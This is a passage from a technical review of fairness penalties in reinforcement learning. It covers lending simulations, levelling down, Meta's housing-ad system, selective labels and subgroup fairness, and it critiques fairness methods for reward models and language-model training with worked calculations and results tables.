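To test this, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a world where scores could fall only after a default and could never rise. As λ rose, Black applicants became less likely to repay. A lender judged by accuracy appeared to improve, while one judged by profits and losses on its loans did not. When decisions affect the population, accuracy may therefore rise because the lender has made some customers less likely to repay, and so easier to classify. Profit is a safer main reward for a lender in this setting.

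### Equal decisions or equal outcomes?

If equal approval rates can widen the gap between groups' credit scores, perhaps the designer should target the scores directly. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* takes this view. It treats long-term fairness as a requirement on the state people end up in, separate from the usual requirements on decisions, so a policy can meet one and fail the other.

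For the lender with perfect foresight, three policies with the same accuracy show how much the distinction matters:

| Approval rate in both groups | Accuracy | Average score change, group 0 | Average score change, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | +22.5 | +22.5 |
| 50% | 85% | +37.5 | −7.5 |
| 60% | 85% | +45.0 | −22.5 |

All three satisfy demographic parity exactly, so any penalty on the approval gap is zero for each. Only the first keeps the difference in average scores from growing, and it does so by refusing half of group 0's repayers. This is another case of levelling down, this time in credit scores, because it does not help group 1.

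The no-harm principle rules out this way of reaching equality: a policy should not narrow a gap by making a group less qualified. Blandin and Kash have proposed giving the agent separate rewards for the lender's utility, for the groups' qualifications and for a small gap between them, with a guarantee of no harm for suitable weights. A short calculation shows why the weights matter. Let Q₀ and Q₁ be the groups' average qualifications, with Q₀ the higher, and let a and b be the weights on the total and on the gap:

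$$a(Q_0+Q_1)-b(Q_0-Q_1)=(a-b)\,Q_0+(a+b)\,Q_1.$$

If b is larger than a, the agent gains by lowering Q₀. If a is at least as large as b, these two terms never reward it for lowering either group's qualifications, and they still give more weight to improving group 1's. The lender's own reward also has to be compatible with this, because an accuracy reward for harmful loans might outweigh both terms.

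Avoiding harm doesn't guarantee equality. A lender with perfect foresight would raise both groups' scores most by approving everyone who would repay and nobody else. Group 0's average score would still pull ahead by 22.5 points per round, because more of its members repay. No approval rule can prevent this without harming someone. The lender would need another tool, such as smaller loans that more people could repay.

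Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the comparison between groups and instead maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, provided that the lender's profit stays within a set amount of its maximum. The lender then approves members of that group down to a repayment probability of two thirds, or until its profit reaches that limit. With the earlier costs, it would lose at most 0.67 on average on each extra loan, compared with a profit of 1 on a repaid one. This seems a better aim than equal approval rates when the purpose is to help people build credit. It may not satisfy people who object to the gap itself, and the average can rise even while some borrowers default and lose 150 points each.

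Any rule that targets outcomes depends on a forecast of what the decisions will do. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending, opioid risk scoring and predictive policing, warns that simulated results are only as valid as the model of the environment. It takes its parameters from earlier studies and checks its conclusions against other analyses rather than real-world events. The choice of parameters can change the results. In tests by Valdrighi and colleagues, the range of weights that were too small tripled when the gain from repaying rose from 37.5 points to 150. A bank could estimate that gain from its own borrowers' later scores, but it would have to lend to some of the people it now rejects to find out what a loan would do for them.

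## How can the penalty fall without decisions becoming fairer?

Training lowers a fairness penalty in whatever way loses the least reward. The penalty depends on only a few numbers, such as two approval rates, and very different policies can produce the same numbers, including some that treat nobody better.

### Rejecting everyone

A lender that rejects every applicant has an approval rate of zero in both groups, so its KL divergence is zero. It also satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. In our example, its accuracy is 55%.

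A lender that can identify every repayer has no reason to do this, since it can reach equal approval rates with an accuracy of 85%. The danger is greatest when the lender knows little. Suppose the applications contain no useful information except the applicant's group. If the lender approves a share p of group 0 and q of group 1, its accuracy is

$$0.55+0.1p-0.2q.$$

Without a penalty, the best policy approves everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1, and is right 65% of the time. If the two groups' approval rates have to be equal, every extra approval lowers accuracy on average, so the best policy is to reject everyone. An absolute-gap penalty leads to this policy once λ exceeds 0.1, and a KL penalty does so at about 0.08.

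A new policy is in a similar position, because it hasn't yet learned which features of an application predict repayment. If it starts rejecting everyone early in training, it may never stop, because without making loans it gets no data on who would have repaid.

A second paper, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), reports agents that behaved this way in a simulation of bail decisions. Each agent gained 0.1 for releasing someone who did not reoffend and lost 0.9 for releasing someone who did. Two of the seven agents released nobody, or almost nobody, and so had no disparity under equal opportunity. One of them finished with exactly its starting balance of 1,000, and no other agent finished with more. The PPO agent, which had no fairness term, finished with 998.6. No agent found a policy that earned more reward, before any fairness penalty, than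 releasing nobody, so changing the penalty weight would not have helped.

A designer can catch this failure by reporting each group's approval rate next to the gap, and by comparing the policy with one that makes the same decision about everyone. Deng and colleagues guarantee every type of applicant a small chance of approval during training, which keeps information about repayment coming in.

### Approving people at random

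The careless lender that Hardt and colleagues warn about approves all of group 0's repayers, who make up 60% of that group, and a random 60% of group 1. Because the approval rates are equal, its KL divergence is zero. Its accuracy is 100% in group 0 but only 46% in group 1, or 73% overall. A lender that chose carefully in both groups could also approve 60% of each, and its accuracy would be 85%.

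Only the accuracy term gives the lender a reason to choose applicants carefully. This incentive works if the lender has useful information about group 1, but a bank with few records of minority borrowers may be unable to tell which applicants will repay. A very large λ also weakens the incentive, because 12 points of accuracy then make little difference to the total reward.

An equal-opportunity penalty would detect the careless lender, but the lender could then satisfy it by approving everyone in group 1, including those who would default. Equalized odds rules out this strategy too.

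### Making everybody worse off

Levelling down is easiest to see in the berry-harvesting game in which *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* tests its algorithm, Fair-PPO. One team of agents prefers red berries and the other prefers blue. Half of each team can move only every second turn, and this slowness is the sensitive attribute. The penalty multiplies the difference between the rewards fast and slow agents have already collected by a weight α, and the difference between their expected future rewards by a weight β.

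Fair-PPO cut the disparity between fast and slow agents by up to 50 to 60% compared with ordinary PPO. These were the four fairest policies under demographic parity:

| Remaining disparity | α | β | Reward lost by slow agents | Reward lost by fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0 | 0.25 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 52% |
| 0.29 | 1 | 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 44% | 45% |

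The paper presents it as a strength of Fair-PPO that both groups made comparable sacrifices. This is a strange thing to praise, because the slow agents were the disadvantaged group and lost about half of what they had.

The losses may account for most of the improvement. The paper defines disparity as a difference between rewards, so it shrinks when all rewards fall by the same proportion. If fast agents earn 100 and slow agents earn 50, and both lose 55%, they end up with 45 and 22.5. The gap also falls by 55%, but slow agents still earn half as much as fast ones. Under the fairest policy in the table, slow agents' rewards rose by only about 7% relative to those of fast agents.

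KL has the same weakness. If our lender halves both approval rates, from 60% and 30% to 30% and 15%, KL falls from 0.192 to 0.072, although people in group 0 are still twice as likely to get a loan. Accuracy falls to 77.5%. The lender could have reached the same KL with an accuracy of about 94% by approving more people in group 1, so a well-trained lender would not lower both rates, although a badly trained one might.

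The AAAI 2026 version of *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* leaves out the 50 to 60% figure and the table of losses, but still finds that fairer policies generally get less reward in the berry game. It also compares Fair-PPO with two older fairness algorithms, FEN and SOTO. FEN had the lowest disparity in the berry game, but its agents ate berries until none were left, and their average rewards were far below those of agents trained with the other algorithms.

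The conference version adds a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Three agents choose wards for patients, assign escorts to patients with impaired mobility, and move doctors between wards.

| Algorithm | Patients treated per day | Disparity | Wait for an escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 105.9 | 6.83 | 3.94 minutes |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 | 4.01 minutes |
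| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 | 3.94 minutes |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 | 4.07 minutes |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 4.51 minutes |

The fairest policy treated 35% fewer patients than PPO, and patients who needed an escort waited slightly longer for one. Dividing the disparity by the number of patients treated is crude, but it reverses the ranking. The result is 0.077 for the fairest policy, 0.064 for PPO and 0.038 for SOTO.

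The penalty may not have caused all of the fall from 106 patients a day to 69. In the results for a second fairness measure, PPO without any penalty treated only 64 patients a day. Since the two sets of results for the unpenalised algorithm differ that much, the fall could also come from differences between training runs.

### Levelling down in Meta's housing ads

Meta has deployed a close relative of a fairness penalty. In 2022 it settled US Department of Justice allegations of discriminatory housing ad delivery by agreeing to make the people who see a housing ad resemble, by sex and estimated race, those the advertiser had made eligible to see it. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which Meta uses for housing ads throughout the US. The system measures the gap between the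 two audiences by total variation distance, and a reinforcement-learning agent adjusts the ad's bids in Meta's auctions. In training, the agent gains a point for each showing to a group that has seen the ad too little and loses a point for each showing to a group that has seen it too much. This reward has no accuracy term, so there is no λ to set, though the auction still takes account of price and quality.

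Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system on for only one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the target from ads that ran with the system, which biases the second result in the system's favor. Ads with the system also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. For a hair-product ad that would otherwise go mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of the ad in four of six comparisons. The two ads in each pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of these differences.

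The measure can also fall without anyone gaining access, because it counts how often an ad appears, not how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would satisfy it perfectly. The settlement also allows 19% of the larger housing ads to exceed the 10% limit for race. In the sample of about 33,000 political ads that Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. The rules would permit Meta to exempt its largest advertisers, though the researchers don't claim that it does.

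In tests, an alternative based on splitting an advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to advertisers. Levelling down was therefore avoidable in this case.

A designer can prevent equality from being reached by making a group worse off by giving each group a baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes requiring equal benefits for the groups while comparing each group with how it would have fared without any fairness requirement. If no group may fall below that level, equality requires raising the worse-off group. Sometimes no policy can do this, so the designer has to accept some inequality. Whether a policy is allowed also depends on which benefit is measured. If the benefit is getting a loan, our lender can satisfy the rule by approving 60% of both groups. But this would lower group 1's average credit score,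 which a no-harm guarantee on qualifications would forbid.

Another remedy is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group instead of equalising rewards. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, note that every group does better this way than under equal rewards. No group can do worse, because if some policy gives every group a reward of v, a policy that maximises the lowest reward gives the worst-off group at least v, and therefore every other group at least v too. By this standard, ordinary PPO is better than the fairest policy in the berry game, because slow agents earned about twice as much under PPO.

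### Outcomes that nobody sees

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, but a lender learns about repayment only from people it approves. It might therefore measure the gap between groups among those people alone. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this gap is always zero, because the approval rate among approved applicants who repay is 100% in every group. A penalty on this gap therefore never changes any decision.

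The lender can instead train a predictor to guess whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show how the predictor's errors distort the result. For each group,

$$\text{observed rate}=\text{true rate}\times\left(1-\frac{r\,\epsilon}{s}\right),$$

where both rates are approval rates among repayers. Here r is the share of the group that the lender rejects, and ε is the average amount by which the predictor overestimates repayment among them. The last quantity, s, is the share of the whole group counted as repayers once the guesses have filled the gaps.

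Suppose the lender approves all of group 0's repayers but only half of group 1's. It approves 15% of group 1 and rejects 85%, including repayers who make up another 15% of the group. Suppose also that the predictor is right about group 0 but predicts that nobody rejected from group 1 would have repaid. For group 1, rε is −0.15 and s is 0.15, so the factor is 2 and the observed rate is 0.5 × 2 = 100%. The observed gap is zero, while the true gap is 50 percentage points. Training can therefore lower the penalty by rejecting people when the predictor underestimates their ability to repay.

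If the designer knew the predictor's errors among rejected applicants, a small observed gap and small errors would together guarantee a small true gap. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate those errors from people whom the lender has approved at some stage, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now rejects. Their algorithm, SELLF, adds two terms to PPO. One subtracts

$$\beta_1\max\left(0,\ |\text{observed gap}|-\tfrac{\omega}{2}\right)$$

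from the advantage, where ω is the largest true gap the designer will accept. The other term, with weight β₂, discourages the lender from rejecting kinds of people it has rarely approved, since it knows least about them.

SELLF was tested on simulated loans, in which a repaid loan earned 0.2 and a default lost 0.8. Profit here is the final balance minus the starting balance of 1,000.

| Agent | True gap in equal opportunity | Profit |
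|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness term | 0.38 | 625 |
| A-PPO, from Yu and colleagues | 0.37 | 627 |
| ELBERT-PO, from Xu and colleagues | 0.30 | 630 |
| A-PPO with access to every outcome | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |

A-PPO and ELBERT-PO had done well in earlier lending simulations, where they had access to data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Without that data, A-PPO was hardly fairer than PPO.

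SELLF's fairness came at the expense of profit, which was 61% lower than PPO's. The difference looks smaller in the published totals, 1,246 for SELLF and 1,625 for PPO, because both include the starting balance. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

In a separate test with β₂ fixed at 0.01, the observed gap fell from 0.30 to 0.02 as the penalty's strength, β₁, rose from 1 to 10. The true gap fell too. The observed gap met the limit when β₁ was 5 or more. At β₁ = 4 it was slightly over the limit, but the reward was higher.

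The method works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, so the lender must make some loans it expects to lose money on. Demographic parity doesn't require these loans, because it compares approval rates, which the lender can calculate without knowing who would repay.

### When a larger weight makes decisions less fair

If training always found the best policy, raising λ could never increase the divergence. Suppose policy 1 is best at weight λ₁ and policy 2 is best at a larger weight λ₂, and let A and D stand for their accuracies and divergences. Then

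$$A_1-\lambda_1D_1\ge A_2-\lambda_1D_2\quad\text{and}\quad A_2-\lambda_2D_2\ge A_1-\lambda_2D_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0, and since λ₂ is the larger weight, D₂ can't exceed D₁. If a larger weight does lead to a larger gap, either training didn't find the best policy or the test measured something other than what the designer penalised.

Fair-PPO's results in the berry game show this kind of reversal. The disparity was 0.29 with both weights set to 1, but 0.23 with weights of 0 and 0.25.

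Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a student course project, found a much sharper one. They studied Aurora, a program that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. They penalised Aurora for exceeding its fair share of a connection:

$$r'=r-\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ x-\hat C/N\right),$$

where x is its speed, Ĉ is its estimate of the connection's capacity and N is the number of programs sharing it. They then made the modified program share a connection with an unmodified copy. The fairness index in their results is 1 when two programs get equal speeds and 0.5 when one takes everything.

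| λ | Fairness index | Modified program | Unmodified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 Mbps | 0.9 Mbps |
| 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 Mbps | 1.2 Mbps |
| 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 Mbps | 1.3 Mbps |
| 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 Mbps | 0.4 Mbps |

Mbrice and Liu attribute this to the first 50 steps of each test, when the modified program has the connection to itself and no penalty applies. With λ = 5, it may have learned to speed up as much as possible during those steps and then hold its position, so that the second program could not catch up.

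This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they trained only one program at each weight, so the collapse might come from a single bad training run. Two unmodified programs scored 0.901, higher than any of the penalised versions. When competing with CUBIC, an older and widely used method, the version with λ = 2 took 13 times as much capacity as CUBIC, while unmodified Aurora took 9.5 times as much.

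The value of 5 doesn't carry over to loans, because a weight depends on the scales of the reward and the penalty. The proposed mechanism could also occur in lending if early decisions give one group a lasting advantage and the penalty starts late. For example, a lender might switch on its penalty only after collecting enough data on both groups, when one group has already built up its credit scores. Our one-step lender has no early period in which this could happen. Mbrice and Liu recommend applying the penalty from the first step. Training several policies at each weight would also help designers see whether a reversal is more than chance.

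### Groups within groups

A penalty can be zero for race and zero for sex while their combinations are far apart. Suppose there are two races, A and B, and the four combinations of race and sex are equally large:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 60% approved | 30% approved | 45% approved |
| Race B | 30% approved | 60% approved | 45% approved |
| Both races | 45% approved | 45% approved | 45% approved |

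KL is zero between the races and between the sexes, but between men of race A and women of race A it is 0.192, as high as for our original lender. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

Closing a gap between races can also create one between the sexes, a risk of correcting one attribute at a time that *InfoFair* (2021) set out to study. For example, a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants from each of two races, and approves 60% of race A and 30% of race B, with no difference between the sexes. It can equalise the races by approving 90% of race B's men while still approving 30% of race B's women, but it then approves 75% of all men and 45% of all women.

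One remedy is to treat every combination of attributes as a separate group, but the number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Ten attributes make 1,024 groups, so 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten per group. Groups that small look unequal by chance even if the lender treats them identically.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, therefore penalise gaps only for single attributes and for combinations of attributes with enough people to measure. Their method trains a classifier against one additional network, however many groups there are. They prove that the error in measuring the largest gap depends mainly on the size of the smallest group included and grows only slowly with the number of groups. The method outperformed the alternatives on standard datasets, most clearly when there were many attributes. But people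 in very small combinations get no direct protection, and a lender may know least about them.

Eaton and colleagues offer a remedy for reinforcement learning. They set a minimum reward α for every group, over a run of H decisions, and train the agent on

$$r+\sum_g \lambda_g\left(r\,1_g-\frac{\alpha}{H}\right),$$

where 1_g is 1 when the current decision concerns group g and 0 otherwise. After each round of training, a second program looks for the group that falls furthest below the minimum and raises its weight λ_g. The second program solves an optimisation problem to find that group, so it doesn't have to check every combination one by one.

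The resulting mixture of policies meets the minimum on average, but a single policy in the mixture may fail a group badly. Eaton and colleagues solve this by counting shortfalls without letting surpluses elsewhere cancel them. They tested the method on artificial networks, not on records of people, and the version they tested isn't guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

### When the majority sets the standard

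Unequal group sizes also affect which group's approval rate changes. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, show that when most of the training data comes from one group, a demographic-parity penalty can shift decisions about everyone towards that group's pattern. Decisions about the minority change because this adds fewer errors in total than changing decisions about the majority.

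We can see this with our lender, using a KL penalty with λ = 0.5 and one group ten times as large as the other:

| Larger group | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Group 0 | 60.0% | 55.5% |
| Group 1 | 34.0% | 30.0% |

If group 0 is the majority, the lender approves many applicants in group 1 who will default. If group 1 is the majority, the lender refuses more than four in ten of the applicants in group 0 who would repay. The lender's decisions about the majority don't change in either case, so all the errors are in its decisions about the minority.

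According to Lei and colleagues, this effect can be considerably stronger with a penalty on the gap between groups than with one based on mutual information. Mutual information averages over the groups, weighted by size, so it also gives a small group's disadvantage less weight.

Their remedy is to train the classifier to perform well even if the groups' proportions differed from those in the data. In their experiments, this reduced the drift towards the majority. Taken to its extreme, the approach would train our lender for whichever mix of groups gave it the lowest accuracy. With a large penalty weight, the lender would then approve 45% of both groups and be 85% accurate in each. If group 0 is ten times as large as group 1, approving 60% of everyone would give higher overall accuracy, 97% rather than 85%, but only 70% accuracy in group 1.

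## Do fairness penalties work when training language models?

A lender's reward is simple because a borrower either repays or defaults. An answer to a question about careers or back pain can be better or worse in many ways, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, describe the usual three stages. The developer first fine-tunes the language model on examples. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt x, and the reward model learns scores r such that

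$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the third stage, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, minus β times its KL divergence from the model it started as. The best policy under that objective is

$$\pi(y\,|\,x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where π_ref is the starting model.

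### What replaces the approval rate?

We can describe how our lender treats a group with two numbers, the shares it approves and rejects. But a language model chooses among more answers than anyone could list, and it may give two people the same advice in different words. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) would like to compare the conclusions, assumptions and tone of answers, but they note in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that there is no general way to extract these from free text.

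Some differences are also desirable. A person's sex should affect advice on cancer screening but not on writing a cover letter. Demir and colleagues therefore sort prompts by whether the person's group matters to a correct answer. Another difficulty, raised by Song and colleagues, is that people from different groups often ask different questions and seldom state their group.

Researchers usually get round this by replacing the text with a number, such as its correctness or its score from the reward model. Comparing scores across prompts can mislead, because the predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves those predictions unchanged, so scores for different prompts have no common zero.

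### Demographic parity in reward models

Song and colleagues define demographic parity for a reward model as equal average scores across groups when the answers are equally good. They collected 2,000 scientific abstracts from each of eight fields, such as physics and economics, and treated the fields as occupational groups. Eight reward models then scored each abstract as a reply to a request to write it. For every model, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

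With 16,000 abstracts, even a slight difference between fields is statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more. The published F-statistics imply that an abstract's field accounts for between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how well the abstracts read, since the test assumes that abstracts are equally good in every field.

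Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest, but the ratio they use means little. They divide the largest gap between fields by the average score, and the zero point of a score is arbitrary. The ratio was 12% and 10% for the two models that rank highest on a standard benchmark and up to 263% for the others, with one model at −112%. By share of variation, the top-ranked model was the second least fair of the eight, at 16%.

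Song (2025), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, reports that a reward model's biases can pass into a language model during training. However, a gap between groups' average scores does not necessarily affect the language model. If the reward model adds a constant to the score of every answer to one group's prompts, the constant cancels in the formula for the best policy. A developer could therefore make the average scores equal by subtracting each group's average, and would end up with the same language model.

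### FARO: constraints on the reward model

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* avoids this problem because its method, FARO, compares answers to the same prompt. For each group i, it calculates the average probability that the reward model assigns to people's actual choice:

$$q_i=E\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\,\big|\,\text{group }i\big],$$

where y_w is the answer people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. The demographic-parity version requires these averages to agree within a tolerance. The "counterfactual" version requires the same among people who share a permitted attribute, such as age. The equalized-odds version makes separate comparisons for pairs that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly.

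These names are misleading. Since y_w is always the preferred answer, q measures how well the model predicts a group's preferences. FARO's demographic parity is therefore closer to equal accuracy than to equal decisions.

FARO is a constraint method whose learned multipliers have an upper limit. It compares every group with one reference group, so ten groups need nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. Two groups that are each within 0.02 of the reference can differ from each other by up to 0.04.

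Each round of training produces a new reward model, and the program averages the parameters of all these models at the end. The paper proves that the remaining violation shrinks with more rounds and with more data on the smallest group. But the proof relies on convexity, which neural networks lack. The printed algorithm also restarts from random parameters in each round, and averaging networks trained from different random starts usually produces a network that performs poorly.

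The main test used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't reveal which of two people fits a description, so the right answer is "unknown". The table gives the bias score on these questions, with accuracy in brackets. A bias score of zero means no bias.

| Language model | Original | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalized odds | FARO, counterfactual |
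|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 (63.9%) | 6.8 (63.2%) | 13.0 (63.7%) | 10.6 (62.9%) |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 (42.1%) | 9.2 (46.6%) | 10.9 (44.0%) | 9.0 (45.9%) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 (59.0%) | 9.1 (59.2%) | 10.9 (57.7%) | 8.0 (58.9%) |

Bias fell in all nine comparisons, by between 5% and 54%, and accuracy changed little except for Phi-3-Mini, where it rose. It is less clear that the constraints caused the improvement, because the table compares FARO with the original language models, not with a reward model that learned from the same preferences without constraints. The reward model also chose the answers, so these figures don't show what happens when a language model trains on its scores.

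In a second test, the reward model picked the least toxic of ten answers. The equalized-odds version cut Gemma's toxicity to 19% of its usual level, but no version lowered the other two models' toxicity by more than 10%.

### What does FARO's drift bound guarantee?

The paper offers a bound on how unfair a language model can become in the third stage:

$$\Delta(\pi)\le\Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

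Here Δ is the largest difference between any two groups in how often they receive a given kind of answer. Pinsker's inequality limits how much one group's rate can change. The square root is twice that limit because two groups' rates can move in opposite directions.

When the starting model is already biased, the bound guarantees very little. Suppose a language model recommends approving loans for 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. Before any training, the bound equals the existing gap of 0.30. Moving both groups to 45% requires a KL of at least 0.048, and at that KL the bound still allows a gap of 0.61. At a KL of 0.245, it allows a gap of 1, the largest possible. Training can easily move a language model that far, because KL adds up over an answer, so 300 words at 0.001 nats each come to 0.3 nats.

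The bound loosens as KL grows, and aggressive training makes KL large. This weakens the paper's conclusion that the bound keeps even aggressive training from making fairness arbitrarily worse. The bound also doesn't depend on the reward model, so it applies equally to FARO's reward and an unconstrained one.

The bound can also fail when one group is small, because the KL term averages over all applicants. Suppose the starting model recommends approval for 50% of both groups, and group 1 supplies 20 of 220 applicants. If training lowers only group 1's rate, to 20%, the average KL is 0.0175 and the bound on the gap is 19 points, but the actual gap is 30 points.

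According to another theorem in the paper, a FARO reward leads to a language model at least as fair as an unconstrained reward would, apart from a small error. The proof doesn't account for cases where two biases cancel. Suppose the model that starts by approving 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 is trained with β = 1. People have no preference between approval and rejection for group 0, but prefer approval 78% of the time for group 1. An unconstrained reward model learns this, and training raises group 1's approval rate to 60%, which closes the gap. FARO can't predict group 0's preferences better than chance, so exact parity forces it to ignore group 1's preferences too, and the gap stays at 30 points.

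### EQPO: reweighting medical cases

EQPO, a method from Dai and colleagues, gives small or badly served groups more weight in the advantage. Its reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, with no penalty or limit on the gap between groups.

The seven datasets contain about 280,000 records, of which 212,000 are chest X-rays. The rest are mammograms (20,000), three sets of skin images (33,000, 10,000 and 2,300), brain CT scans (2,500) and lung ultrasound (362). The groups were men, women and four age bands, so the results don't cover differences by race.

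| Base model | Training | F1 | Largest F1 gap | Gap in true-positive rate | Gap in false-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B | GRPO | 0.301 | 0.092 | 10.4 points | 16.6 points |
| QoQ-Med3-8B | EQPO | 0.302 | 0.053 | 5.5 points | 22.7 points |
| QoQ-Med3-8B | EQPO, no group labels | 0.294 | 0.072 | 5.7 points | 30.6 points |
| MedGemma-4B | GRPO | 0.312 | 0.080 | 6.5 points | 22.4 points |
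| MedGemma-4B | EQPO | 0.322 | 0.072 | 6.7 points | 11.7 points |
| MedGemma-4B | EQPO, no group labels | 0.351 | 0.107 | 11.6 points | 25.2 points |

With group labels, EQPO kept F1 about level on the first model and raised it by 3% on the second. It narrowed the F1 gap on both, though by only 9% on MedGemma. On QoQ-Med3, the gap in the false-discovery rate (the share of positive diagnoses that are wrong) widened by more than a third. EQPO doesn't seem to narrow the F1 gap mainly by lowering scores for the better-performing groups, since F1 on MedGemma rose in 25 of 33 demographic groups.

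Dai and colleagues report in their summary a 27.2% cut in the false-discovery gap on MedGemma and a 12.5% rise in F1, but no single system achieved both. The version with group labels cut the gap by that amount relative to an older fairness method. The F1 gain came from the version without labels, which had wider gaps than GRPO on all three measures in the table.

That version is for hospitals that lack demographic records. The model writes ten answers for each case, and a clustering algorithm groups cases with similar sets of rewards. The program treats these clusters as demographic groups. This method mostly finds difficult cases, which may or may not belong to a minority. The clusters' agreement with the hidden groups was 0.109, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

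In the mammogram data, 33% of the patients in one cluster were over 75, compared with 3% in the other. The first cluster received an average weight of 2.1. The second received 0.001, which almost removes it from training. The clustering also seems to depend on the order of the answers. If two cases each have five correct answers, but one has them in the first five places and the other in the last five, they are further apart than either is from a case with no correct answers. Sorting the rewards before clustering would fix this.

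### Penalties in the reward or the loss

The closest match to the lender's absolute-gap penalty is in Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*. They gave the same factual question to eight copies of a model, each answering an invented person from a different social group, and rewarded each answer with

$$r_{\text{truth}}+\lambda_{\text{pref}}\,r_{\text{pref}}-\lambda_{\text{cons}}\left|r_{\text{truth}}-\bar r_{\text{truth}}\right|.$$

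The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second rewards a style that suits the person. The penalty is the distance between this answer's correctness and the average over all eight. The model was then fine-tuned on recorded answers, with more weight on those that led to high rewards and an extra term that favours balance between groups.

On a stereotype test with the preferred style stated in the prompt, accuracy rose from 32% to 79%, and the worst-off group's shortfall from the average fell from 10.0 points to 1.5. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the consistency component, the shortfall was 5.6 points, so the penalty seems to help reduce it.

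The benefit didn't always carry over to new material. On general-knowledge questions, again with the style stated, TriAlign raised accuracy from 75% to 83% but only reduced the worst-off group's shortfall from 8.1 to 7.4 points. A rival method had a shortfall of 2.1 points and an accuracy of 76%. When the prompt didn't state the style, TriAlign's shortfall was 0.5 points.

This penalty can discourage a correct answer. If seven copies are wrong, the eighth earns 1 for being right but loses 0.875λ for differing from the others. When the weight λ is above about 1.14, the eighth would score higher by being wrong too.

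*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) penalises the difference in entropy between answers to a man and to a woman, where entropy measures how varied the symbols in the text are. Entropy is a poor measure of content, because shuffling an answer's words doesn't change it, and advice to become a nurse can have the same entropy as advice to become an engineer. After training, the average difference on job questions fell from 0.06 to zero, but the original difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

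Other recent methods work outside the reward or make no comparison between groups. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a method for models that describe images, adds a mutual-information penalty to the loss so that the model's internal states carry less information about a person's group. *BiasGRPO* (2026) rewards answers using a learned bias score for each individual answer.

Demir and colleagues tested two penalties on pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's race or gender. The first, added to the loss, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. The second, applied through the reward, is half the squared difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers.

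| Method | What it compares | Where it acts | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* | How well the reward model predicts each group's preferences | Reward model's loss | Constraint |
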